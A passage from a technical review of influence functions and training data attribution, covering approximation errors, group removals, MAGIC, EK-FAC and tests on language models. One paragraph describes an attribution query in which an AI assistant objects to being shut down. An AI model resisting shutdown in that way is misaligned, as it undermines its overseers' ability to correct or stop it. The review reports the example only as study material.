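| Multilayer perceptron (MLP), FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

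Linearization and solver error were tiny in the image models. They were clearly measurable in the transformer, the only language model, where together they made up about 5% of the sum of the five parts.

The distances alone don't show that linearization is accurate. Removing one example among thousands has a small effect, so a small error in absolute terms could still be large compared with that effect. The correlations are a better test. They compare the predicted changes in test loss on MNIST with three versions of the actual change:

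| Model | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

For the MLP, influence functions had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, but a rank correlation of 0.01. The difference suggests that a few extreme values produced the negative correlation, so it doesn't mean that influence functions order examples backwards. Another table in the paper gives −0.10 for an MLP on MNIST. Influence functions agree much more consistently with the PBRF, although LeNet's rank correlation was only 0.52.

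Bae and colleagues also varied the MLP's settings. Wider networks had less linearization error, as the theory predicts, and weight decay reduced every part of the error. Stronger damping reduced linearization and solver error but increased the proximity gap. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues found. Basu and colleagues also report that retraining from scratch and from the trained weights gave similar results, whereas Bae and colleagues found a large warm-start gap in most of their networks.

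### How small the solver error is

The solver finds (G + λI)⁻¹g for a gradient g by repeating the update

v ← v − α[(G + λI)v − g]

with a small step size α. This is gradient descent on a quadratic, so it converges quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in flat ones. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after T updates acts approximately like extra damping of 1/(αT).

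With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 updates, the extra damping is 0.1. If the intended damping is 0.001, the full calculation should multiply the gradient by about 91 in a direction with curvature 0.01, but the unfinished calculation multiplies it by only about 9. For the LiSSA settings that Bae and colleagues list, the same formula gives extra damping between 0.001 and 0.1, compared with an intended 0.001 in most experiments.

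Bae and colleagues could easily have missed an error of this kind, because they measured distances between outputs on the training data, and those outputs barely change along flat directions. The linearized model they used for comparison also came from a limited number of gradient steps, so it may have the same error.

EK-FAC is a faster alternative that approximates the curvature separately for each layer and inverts that approximation directly. More computation cannot remove the error the approximation introduces. ASTRA, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses EK-FAC to rescale the iterative updates so that flat directions converge faster. It usually converged in fewer than 200 updates.

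Wang and colleagues evaluated ASTRA with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over many retrainings on random subsets of the training data. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, the score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging over several trained models. Part of that gain came from averaging, but ASTRA also beat EK-FAC in most settings when each used a single model. Scores fell when Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature directions.

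These retrainings left out half the data, so the scores don't directly measure the effect of one deletion. They still show that solver error can noticeably worsen predictions of real retraining, even when it barely affects the training outputs.

### Whether answering a different question rescues the method

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the usual one, and are not fragile. Their conclusion is mostly convincing for the mathematical approximation, and a better Taylor formula would not remove most of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining.

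Whether the different answer is useful depends on the purpose. To test a way of finding wrong labels, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training examples and ranked all the examples by their predicted effect on their own loss. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the corrupted examples. This use needs only a score that picks out unusual examples, not an accurate prediction of retraining. But someone who wants to know whether a model would have learned a fact without a certain document is asking about a model trained from scratch, which the PBRF does not describe. The PBRF also depends on λ, which researchers often choose for numerical reasons.

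In a further experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and used the difference between the results. This removes most of the effect of the extra training. The correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. Influence functions can therefore partly predict the effect of leaving out an example in ordinary training, at least when that training starts from the trained weights and lasts a limited time.

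### Predictions that fade as training continues

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined what happens as that time grows. They first proved that the formula does not need a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, then the slightly reweighted loss also has such a point nearby, and H⁻¹∇ℓ gives the direction toward it. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

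To see what retraining does, let r be the derivative of the current weights with respect to ε. For gradient descent with step size η, it changes at each step according to

r ← (I − ηH)r + η∇ℓ

The first term carries forward the effects of earlier steps, and the second is the example's direct effect on the current step. The earlier effects shrink in directions where the curvature is between 0 and 2/η and grow where it is negative. Schioppa and colleagues found an eigenvalue of about −5 in their ResNet. With a step size of 0.01, this curvature would multiply a difference between two runs by 1.05 at every step, or by about 130 over 100 steps if the curvature stayed the same.

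They bound the distance between the original and reweighted runs by

CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

where S is the sum of all the step sizes, C measures how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights. An upper bound doesn't prove that runs separate this quickly, so they also measured the distance. In BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned on film reviews, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it grew roughly exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

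The influence scores also became less predictive as training continued. From a saved checkpoint, Schioppa and colleagues slightly reduced the weight of one of 32 training examples, continued training and measured the change in loss on 16 test examples. They kept the order of the batches and all other random choices the same. For BERT, the correlation between the measured changes and the influence scores was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

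Schioppa and colleagues conclude that the first-order expansion in ε breaks down. Their bound alone doesn't show this, because it is still proportional to ε for any fixed training time, so a linear approximation could remain accurate for a small enough reweighting. The predictions could also lose accuracy because H⁻¹∇ℓ describes a nearby minimum rather than the derivative r along the actual run. Exact differentiation through training can distinguish the two explanations because it calculates r.

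Influence scores remain useful over short periods of training. To correct a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues changed the labels of the 50 training examples that most supported it and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On the film reviews, this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but on CIFAR-10 it worked only slightly better.

### A distribution of trained models

Two runs on the same data also end with different weights if they start from different random values or see the examples in a different order. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models. They argue that leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test.

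Suppose the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example changes its average by 0.001. Measuring that change with a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 80,000 independent runs with the example and 80,000 without it. With only one retraining per example, the correlation between predicted and measured changes would be close to zero even if every predicted average were perfect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common attribution methods can approximate the effect of one deletion well when they are compared with the distribution of outcomes across runs instead of a single run.

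Averages can also miss part of the effect. In a small regression problem, removing one example hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. Another example would have ranked as the most influential if only the average had been considered.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence formula without assuming a convex loss. If training settles at a local minimum, H and ∇ℓ become constant, and r stops changing when Hr = ∇ℓ. So r approaches H⁻¹∇ℓ, plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the path training took. The theorem requires step sizes that shrink toward zero at a suitable rate, nonzero curvatures that are bounded away from zero, and a removed example whose gradient has no component in the flat directions.

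They compared r with the influence formula during training on a regression task about the strength of concrete. The correlation between the predicted changes reached about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller steps. The flat directions contributed very little. This contrasts with the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues observed, but their networks had not settled in the way the theorem requires. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the finite change of 1/N sends an individual run to a different minimum, and two such runs can end far apart even if the distributions they come from are almost identical.

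### Influence that peaks and changes sign

A single score computed at the end of training also doesn't show when an example had its effect. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to predict the features of animals and plants. The network learned in stages, first distinguishing animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual kinds of mammal.

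Researchers repeated training without one object and compared the losses with those of the original run at every point. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hurt while it was separating mammals from birds, most of all as it began to learn that distinction. When the researchers removed an example for only a short period, the effect was largest if the example's estimated influence peaked during that period.

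Like the two-weight network, this one has no activation functions but is still nonlinear in its weights. Each object has its own input, so a single layer would give each object separate weights, and training on dogs could not affect the output for sparrows. In the two-layer network, dogs and sparrows share the second layer, and their effect on each other depends on what the first layer has learned so far.

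To estimate influence at intermediate points, where the inverse Hessian is unreliable, Lee and colleagues used a Bayesian influence function. It samples many weight settings around a checkpoint and computes −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), the negative covariance of the losses on two examples. If the samples divide between two solutions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance contains the term

p(1 − p)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)

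where a and b are the average losses under each solution. Suppose both losses differ by 2 between the solutions. The term is then 1 when the samples divide evenly, but only 0.19 when 95% of them are in one solution. Influence can therefore peak as a network passes from one solution to another.

In Pythia, a family of open language models, the estimated influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to rise after about 128 training steps, peaked at around step 30,000 and then fell. Lee and colleagues did not check these estimates by retraining. But in a smaller language model, extra weight on repeated patterns sped up learning to continue them much more if it came just as that ability began to form than if it came earlier. Adding up influence over a whole run could hide such effects, because an example that helps at one stage and hurts at another may have a total near zero.

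## Retraining without many examples at once

Questions about training data often concern groups of examples, such as everything one author wrote or all the records from one hospital. The standard influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Even if each estimate is accurate by itself, the error of the sum grows with the share of the data removed.

For a mean, we can calculate this error exactly. Suppose 100 numbers have a mean of 5 and we remove 20 whose mean is 9. The other 80 have a mean of 4, so the true change is −1. The influence formula divides by the original 100 and predicts 20 × (5 − 9)/100 = −0.8. If we remove k of n numbers, the formula predicts (n − k)/n of the true change. Its prediction is 1% too small when we remove 1% of the data, 20% too small when we remove 20%, and 50% too small when we remove 50%.

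This model is linear in its only weight, and its loss is exactly quadratic. The error comes from treating the trained weight as linear in the data weights, which are the factors that multiply each example's loss during training (1 for an ordinary example, 0 for a removed one). As with a single removal, the formula ignores the curvature lost when examples are removed. A Newton step on the remaining data divides the gradient by the remaining curvature, 80, and gives exactly −1.

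### Large groups in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested larger removals on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. With weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so retraining has only one correct result. On each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 different groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Some groups were random. Others were chosen to change the model as much as possible when removed, by grouping examples that were similar or had unusually large influence scores.

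The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were often far too small. The exception was groups whose removal lowered the test loss. For natural groups, the correlation was 1 when each group contained the examples that one automatic rule labeled, and 0.77 to 0.86 when each contained the sentences that one crowdworker wrote.

Koh and colleagues also tried a Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed group. It matched retraining closely in most cases, so most of the error in the influence estimates came from using a Hessian that still included the group.

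They then showed that the high correlations are not guaranteed by constructing artificial data with groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. Even when each group consists of copies of a single example, the estimate can be far too small for one group and nearly right for another. It is far too small when few of the remaining examples provide information about the same combination of weights as the removed ones.

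Suppose a model estimates the average house price in each of two towns, with a separate weight for each town. It has 10 sales from the first town and 100 from the second. If we remove five sales from the first town, the influence formula predicts only half of the true change in that town's average. If we remove five from the second, it predicts 95%. If the true changes were 1.0 and 0.8, the formula would predict 0.5 and 0.76, ranking the two groups in the wrong order.

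### What each estimate recomputes

A Newton step requires a new matrix inversion for every group. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction that requires less computation. It takes a separate Newton step for each removed example and adds up the results. In logistic regression, this means dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, the fraction of the curvature in the example's own direction that comes from that example. For the mean of 100 numbers, each number has a leverage of 1/100.

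In a later paper, they add a second factor of n/(n − k) for the overall loss of data. The four estimates give these results for the mean above, whose true value after the removal is 4:

| Estimate | Data used for the curvature | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | All 100 numbers | 4.20 |
| Rescaled influence | The other 99, separately for each removed number | 4.19 |
| Doubly rescaled influence | The same, with the total multiplied by 100/80 | 3.99 |
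| Newton step | The remaining 80 | 4.00 |

The first rescaling barely helps here because a model with one weight and 100 examples has tiny leverages. Rescaling matters much more when the number of weights is close to the number of examples. In ordinary least squares, the leverages add up to the number of weights, so their average is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. One of the image datasets that Rubinstein and Hopkins used has 2,048 features and 9,600 examples, which would give an average leverage of about 0.21 without regularization. For an example with that leverage, the influence formula has to be scaled up by about 27%.

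When weights outnumber examples, a single example may almost alone determine some combination of weights. Removing it takes away nearly all the curvature in that direction. Without regularization, the leverage can reach 1, which makes the correction infinite.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regression on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the results of retraining than ordinary influence estimates were, and they usually agreed with the Newton step. Their advantage over ordinary influence grew with fewer examples and shrank with stronger regularization.

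These results help explain the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found. If most examples have similar leverages, the influence formula underestimates their effects by similar factors, so it still ranks groups well. On a dataset of cats and dogs, however, the factors depended on how the groups were chosen, and ordinary influence ranked them incorrectly.

Rescaling works less well when the removed examples are similar. In the first town above, each sale has a leverage of 0.1, so rescaling raises the prediction from 0.5 to only 0.56 of the true change, because each correction accounts for the loss of one sale when five are removed together. The proof that rescaled influence stays close to the Newton step therefore assumes that different examples affect nearly unrelated directions in weight space.

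### How the errors grow

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, calculated how the errors depend on the number of examples n, the number of weights d and the number of removed examples k. They studied logistic regression with normally distributed features. For a random group, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that:

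- the Newton step differs from retraining by kd/n²
- the influence estimate differs from the Newton step by (k + d)√(kd)/n²

Removing a random group changes the weights by about √(kd)/n. Dividing each method's error by this change gives a relative error of about √(kd)/n for the Newton step and (k + d)/n for the influence estimate. In the influence estimate's error, k/n is the share of data removed, as in the example of the mean, and d/n is the average leverage. Rescaling by leverage corrects the d/n part, and the extra factor of n/(n − k) corrects the k/n part.

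If the model has 100 times as many weights as there are removed examples, the Newton step's relative error is about a tenth of the influence estimate's. For the worst possible group of a given size, the Newton step is still clearly more accurate when weights far outnumber removed examples, but the bounds show no such advantage in the reverse case.

The theorem assumes that k and d are both much smaller than √n, so with a million examples, it covers removing far fewer than 1,000 of them (0.1%). Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for larger random removals. In their experiments on artificial data and film reviews, the Newton step and doubly rescaled influence were substantially more accurate than the other two estimates, especially when larger groups were removed.

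A more general theorem in the same paper also applies to some nonconvex losses. It requires the loss to curve upward strongly only near the point where the Newton step lands, whereas earlier proofs required this everywhere. It guarantees that the loss on the remaining data has a local minimum near that point. A neural network retrained from scratch may still end at a different minimum.

### Interactions within a group

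Better estimates of the trained weights do not remove every error, because the usual formula also treats the test loss as linear in those weights. Suppose the test loss is half the squared error and the test target in the example of the mean is 5, so the loss starts at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is also zero, so the summed influence scores predict no change for any group. But removing the 20 numbers raises the loss to 0.5.

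*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for the curvature of the test loss to the influence formula. Here the extra term predicts a rise of 0.32. The remaining gap arises because the influence formula predicts a shift of 0.8 instead of 1. In larger models, the term includes a contribution from every pair of removed examples, which depends on whether the two examples shift the weights in similar directions.

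The method ranked groups substantially better than summed influence on six combinations of datasets and models, including a ResNet-9 image classifier. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and co-workers instead added a second-order term to the predicted weights. This correction worked less well on nonlinear models, where the trained weights may not change smoothly with the data weights.

The same pairwise term is useful for choosing data to add. Two similar examples with the same label are partly redundant, so the benefit of adding both is usually smaller than the sum of their scores. Selecting the examples with the highest individual scores can therefore produce a repetitive training set. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method that penalized this overlap beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks.

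A sum near zero can also hide large effects that cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measured how much influence scores vary within a group. Groups with more variation tended to have larger errors in three kinds of model. They then split each group into two clusters and adjusted each cluster's contribution, using a formula that accounts for the curvature lost with the removed examples. This is in effect a damped Newton step restricted to two directions.

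They judged the predictions by R², which penalizes errors in the size of the predictions as well as in their order. R² rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a ResNet-9 with 1% removed. On MNIST with 10% removed, a single adjustment for the whole group already gave an R² of 0.993, and separate adjustments for the two clusters raised it only to 0.995.

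Choi and colleagues compared their predictions with the PBRF, so these figures do not measure agreement with ordinary retraining. The PBRF excludes most of the mismatch that Bae and colleagues found between influence estimates and retraining. The groups were also random, so the test does not show how well the correction works for a group of closely related examples.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

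For neural networks, a larger problem is that the derivative itself may be wrong. The usual influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and uses an approximate inverse Hessian. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids both by differentiating through every step of the training run.

They first fix every random choice, including the initial weights and the order of the examples, so the same data weights always produce the same trained model. This removes the random variation that makes ordinary retraining a noisy test. It also changes the question to how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

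For plain gradient descent with step size η, the calculation works as follows:

1. Train the model, then calculate the gradient v of the chosen output with respect to the final weights.
2. Go back to the last training step. Each example i in that step's batch contributes −η∇ℓᵢ · v to the derivative of the output with respect to its data weight, where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of its loss at the weights before the step.
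3. Replace v by (I − ηH)v, where H is the Hessian of the batch's loss at those weights. The new v is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights before the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start of training and add up the contributions of each example.

Schioppa and colleagues computed the same derivative forward through training, which gives the effect of one example on all the weights. A backward calculation gives the effect of all the examples on one output. It needs the weights from every earlier step, so the software saves the weights from a few steps and recomputes the rest. The backward calculation never inverts a Hessian and does not require training to reach a minimum.

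The derivative is useful only if training responds smoothly to the data weights. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect on the output. Many standard training routines don't respond this way, so Ilyas and Engstrom modified them. Their image classifier uses a smooth form of pooling, the operation that summarizes neighboring values. For language models, they added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer to keep the derivatives from becoming enormous. Another option is to train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate through only the rest, but this ignores any influence the data had during those first steps.

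### How accurate the exact derivative is

Ilyas and Engstrom measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), here the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses over many retrainings on random subsets. Because the LDS uses only ranks, it does not fall when all the predictions are too small by the same factor. For example, the influence formula for a mean would have a perfect LDS even with half the data removed.

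With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses well, whereas the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, were off by orders of magnitude.

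All three methods extrapolate linearly from the full dataset to the reduced one and differ only in the slope they use. The large improvement therefore shows that much of the earlier failure came from a poorly estimated derivative. It is also evidence against Schioppa and colleagues' view that the first-order expansion itself breaks down, because MAGIC uses the same kind of expansion and works well for small removals.

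The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate how data affect an average model, while this test measures their effect on a single run with fixed random choices. The modified training routines also favor any method based on derivatives. Standard routines that respond erratically to small changes in the data might be much harder to predict.

### Curvature in the data weights

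MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20% of it. Its derivative is exact and the random choices are fixed, so apart from rounding errors, this loss of accuracy must come from curvature with respect to the data weights. That curvature can be large even if the network is linear in its own weights.

Suppose a weight starts at 0 and only one training example affects it, moving it toward 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the weight exceeds 0.9999 after 100 steps. Halving the example's data weight would slow learning, but the weight would still reach 0.994. Removing the example would leave it at 0. The exact derivative with respect to the data weight describes only tiny changes, so extrapolating from it to removal gives a drop of about 0.0003 in the trained weight, when the actual drop is almost 1.

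Tests on random subsets provide little evidence about cases where every example of a particular fact or style is removed. When examples are removed at random, most of what they taught the model is usually also in the examples that remain. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) raises this objection to additive methods in general and adds that more computation cannot reduce the error from adding up separate effects.

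Gunn instead uses higher-order derivatives with respect to the data weights. In the example above, the first-order formula captures about 0.03% of the change, a tenth-order formula about 58% and a fifteenth-order formula about 96%. A real dataset has far too many higher-order derivatives to store, since even the second order has one for every pair of examples. So he calculates random combinations of them by moving all the data weights together in random directions, and uses these combinations to estimate the effect of removing any chosen small group of examples.

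Gunn proves that this can make the error as small as desired if the terms of the Taylor series shrink fast enough, a condition he calls stability. The condition held in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. But in the one-weight example, the terms grow until about the tenth order, so stability may fail for data that no other examples can replace. The method also needs roughly 1/ε² times the computation and storage of ordinary training to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. An error of 0.1 would take on the order of 100 times the computation of one training run and 100 times the storage of one model.

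### The cost of many queries

MAGIC needs only one backward calculation to predict how removing any group of training examples would change a single test output. In practice, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, the calculation took about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs a new calculation for every test output, while the other two methods need hardly any more computation for additional outputs.

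Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by combining test outputs. If the backward calculation starts from a weighted sum of several outputs' gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Chen and colleagues run it on a limited number of such sums and estimate the individual scores from the results. For each sum, they also run a forward calculation, which provides the information needed to separate the outputs.

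They propose two ways to choose the sums. MAGE tries to reproduce the whole table of influence scores accurately, whereas SPELL tries to achieve a high LDS. These are the LDS values for 500 test outputs:

| Method | Backward calculations | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
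| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

With 100 calculations on CIFAR-10, MAGE reproduced the table of scores with a relative error of 16%, compared with 78% for SPELL, but had a lower LDS than SPELL. A few test outputs have much larger influence scores than the rest, so they dominate the table's error, whereas the LDS weights all outputs equally. With a tenth of the backward calculations, SPELL's LDS was less than half of MAGIC's on both datasets.

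MAGIC's accuracy also depends on more than the share of data removed. Removing 5% of the data instead of 1% clearly lowered the LDS for the image classifier, which was trained from scratch, but not for the language model, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Starting from a pretrained model may make the outcome more nearly linear in the data weights, but the two experiments also used different architectures, optimizers and data, so they do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

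## Tests of influence scores on language model training text

A full leave-one-out test of a language model would need a separate training run for every text in the corpus, which is impractical even for small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences, and a run typically took 23 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, leaving out each sentence in turn would take one processor about 6,400 years, and random variation between runs would still hide most of the effects.

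Researchers therefore rely on weaker tests. They compare influence scores with a substitute for retraining, such as the PBRF, which describes a model that stays close to its current weights and outputs. They also check whether the highest-scoring texts have the expected content, or remove a large group of texts at once and retrain only a few times.

### How EK-FAC makes the scores computable

Iterative solvers can need thousands of steps to multiply the gradient of a single query (the model output to explain) by (G + λI)⁻¹. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC instead, which let them compute scores for models with up to 52 billion weights. The method has four steps:

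1. Treat the weight matrices as independent of one another, so that G splits into one block per matrix.
2. On a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient s at its output. Assume that a and s are statistically independent. The block is then approximately A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ, S is the average of ssᵀ, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.
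3. Combine the eigenvectors of A and S to get those of the block. A simpler method, K-FAC, multiplies the eigenvalues of A and S to estimate the curvature in each direction. EK-FAC measures that curvature again with another pass over the data.
4. Divide the query gradient's component in each direction by the curvature plus λ.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each.

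The other step that takes a lot of computation is calculating the gradients of the training texts, which for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. In one, they selected 10,000 candidate texts by keyword search, which misses texts that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it. In the other, they computed each training gradient once and compared it with many compressed query gradients.

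Later methods compress the training gradients too. *Under the Influence* multiplies each gradient matrix on both sides by random matrices of 1s and −1s, which approximately preserves inner products. This reduces a 1,024 × 4,096 gradient to 64 × 64, about a thousandfold, making it small enough to store and reuse for every query.

### What the 2023 study validated

Grosse and colleagues compared their EK-FAC influence scores with the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. The scores agreed with the PBRF about as well as those from the iterative solver LiSSA, and better than plain inner products of gradients. The team did not repeat this comparison on their three larger models, and they did not retrain any language model with selected texts removed.

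The scores suggested that most outputs depend on many texts. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, no text had a score above 1 for any of eight queries. A score of 1 means adding one copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7.

Larger models also had more abstract matches. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the highest-scoring texts only shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the highest-scoring text was a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. The scene could plausibly have affected the answer, but the study did not test this by retraining.

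### A negative result on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-weight models with LoRA on datasets in which each example belonged to a known group. They then checked whether the top-ranked training example for a test prompt came from the expected group. For comparison, they ranked examples by how similar their internal representations were to the prompt's. These are the success rates for Llama 2:

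| Training data | Gradient inner product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Sentences with five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten kinds of sentence transformation | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

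Twenty of the 250 examples were harmful, so a random choice would succeed 8% of the time. Two of the influence methods did far worse than that, possibly because a few harmless examples with very large gradients topped nearly every ranking. Later methods reduce this problem by scaling all gradients to the same length.

Li and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that the damping is much larger than the curvature, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the score reduces to an inner product of gradients. This would explain why LiSSA and the plain inner product gave such similar results. But their argument relies on H having low rank, which doesn't guarantee that I/λ is a good approximation. In a direction with curvature 10 and damping 0.1, (H + λI)⁻¹ multiplies the gradient by about 0.1, while I/λ multiplies it by 10, and gradients often lie mainly in such high-curvature directions.

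The second cause is that fine-tuning may not have converged, which makes the gradients unstable. The third is that changes in the weights may not reflect changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights the same distance, yet only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. But influence functions use the direction of a weight change as well as its distance, so the equal distances are not evidence against them.

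The test also assumes that examples from the expected group are the most influential. Li and colleagues checked this only indirectly, by fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected. On the emotion and transformation datasets, selecting examples by representation similarity gave better models than selecting them by influence.

### Filtering a grammatical pattern out of the corpus

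*Under the Influence* reports a more controlled test. The researchers first remove every sentence with a chosen property from the corpus. They then train one model on the full corpus and another on the remaining sentences, to verify that the first model learned the property from the removed sentences. Finally, they compute influence scores for sentences from the full corpus and count how many of the ten highest-scoring ones have the property.

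The models have the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 125 or 356 million weights. The researchers trained them on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and scored a sample of 5 million sentences. They compared three methods, which use the same compressed gradients but treat curvature differently:

- Gradient similarity (GradSim) ignores curvature.
- TrackStar estimates it from the average products of the compressed gradients' entries, using both training texts and queries.
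- K-FAC uses the product A ⊗ S. The researchers left out the EK-FAC correction because it barely changed the results.

All three scale the gradients to equal length, so the scores are cosines between −1 and 1 and don't predict the size of an effect.

Each grammar query is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A pair counts only if the full model prefers the correct sentence and the filtered model does not. The ranking uses the score for the correct sentence minus the score for the incorrect one. These are the results for 5.6 billion tokens:

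| Pattern | Correct / incorrect | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered | GradSim: top ten with pattern | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negation or question | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
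| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. BM25, a standard keyword search, found sentences with reflexives every time, matched K-FAC on question word order and did worse on the other two patterns. The setup guaranteed its perfect result on reflexives, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the reflexive, such as "himself", and the filter defines the pattern by the presence of such a word.

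Most of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the pattern. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" might rank highly. The researchers identified these relations by inspection and automatic matching, and did not retrain the model without the related sentences.

Several details make the exact percentages uncertain. When the researchers adjusted the preference test for sentence length, different pairs qualified and K-FAC's rate on reflexives rose from 30% to 46%. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question word order had only 62% recall and 62% precision. For reflexives and for words like "anymore", the rankings were much worse without the incorrect sentence, which people rarely have when they want to explain a real output.

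### Filtering out facts

For facts, the researchers used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed sentences that mention both entities in a relation, or only one if it is uncommon. Because their main corpus covered few of these facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

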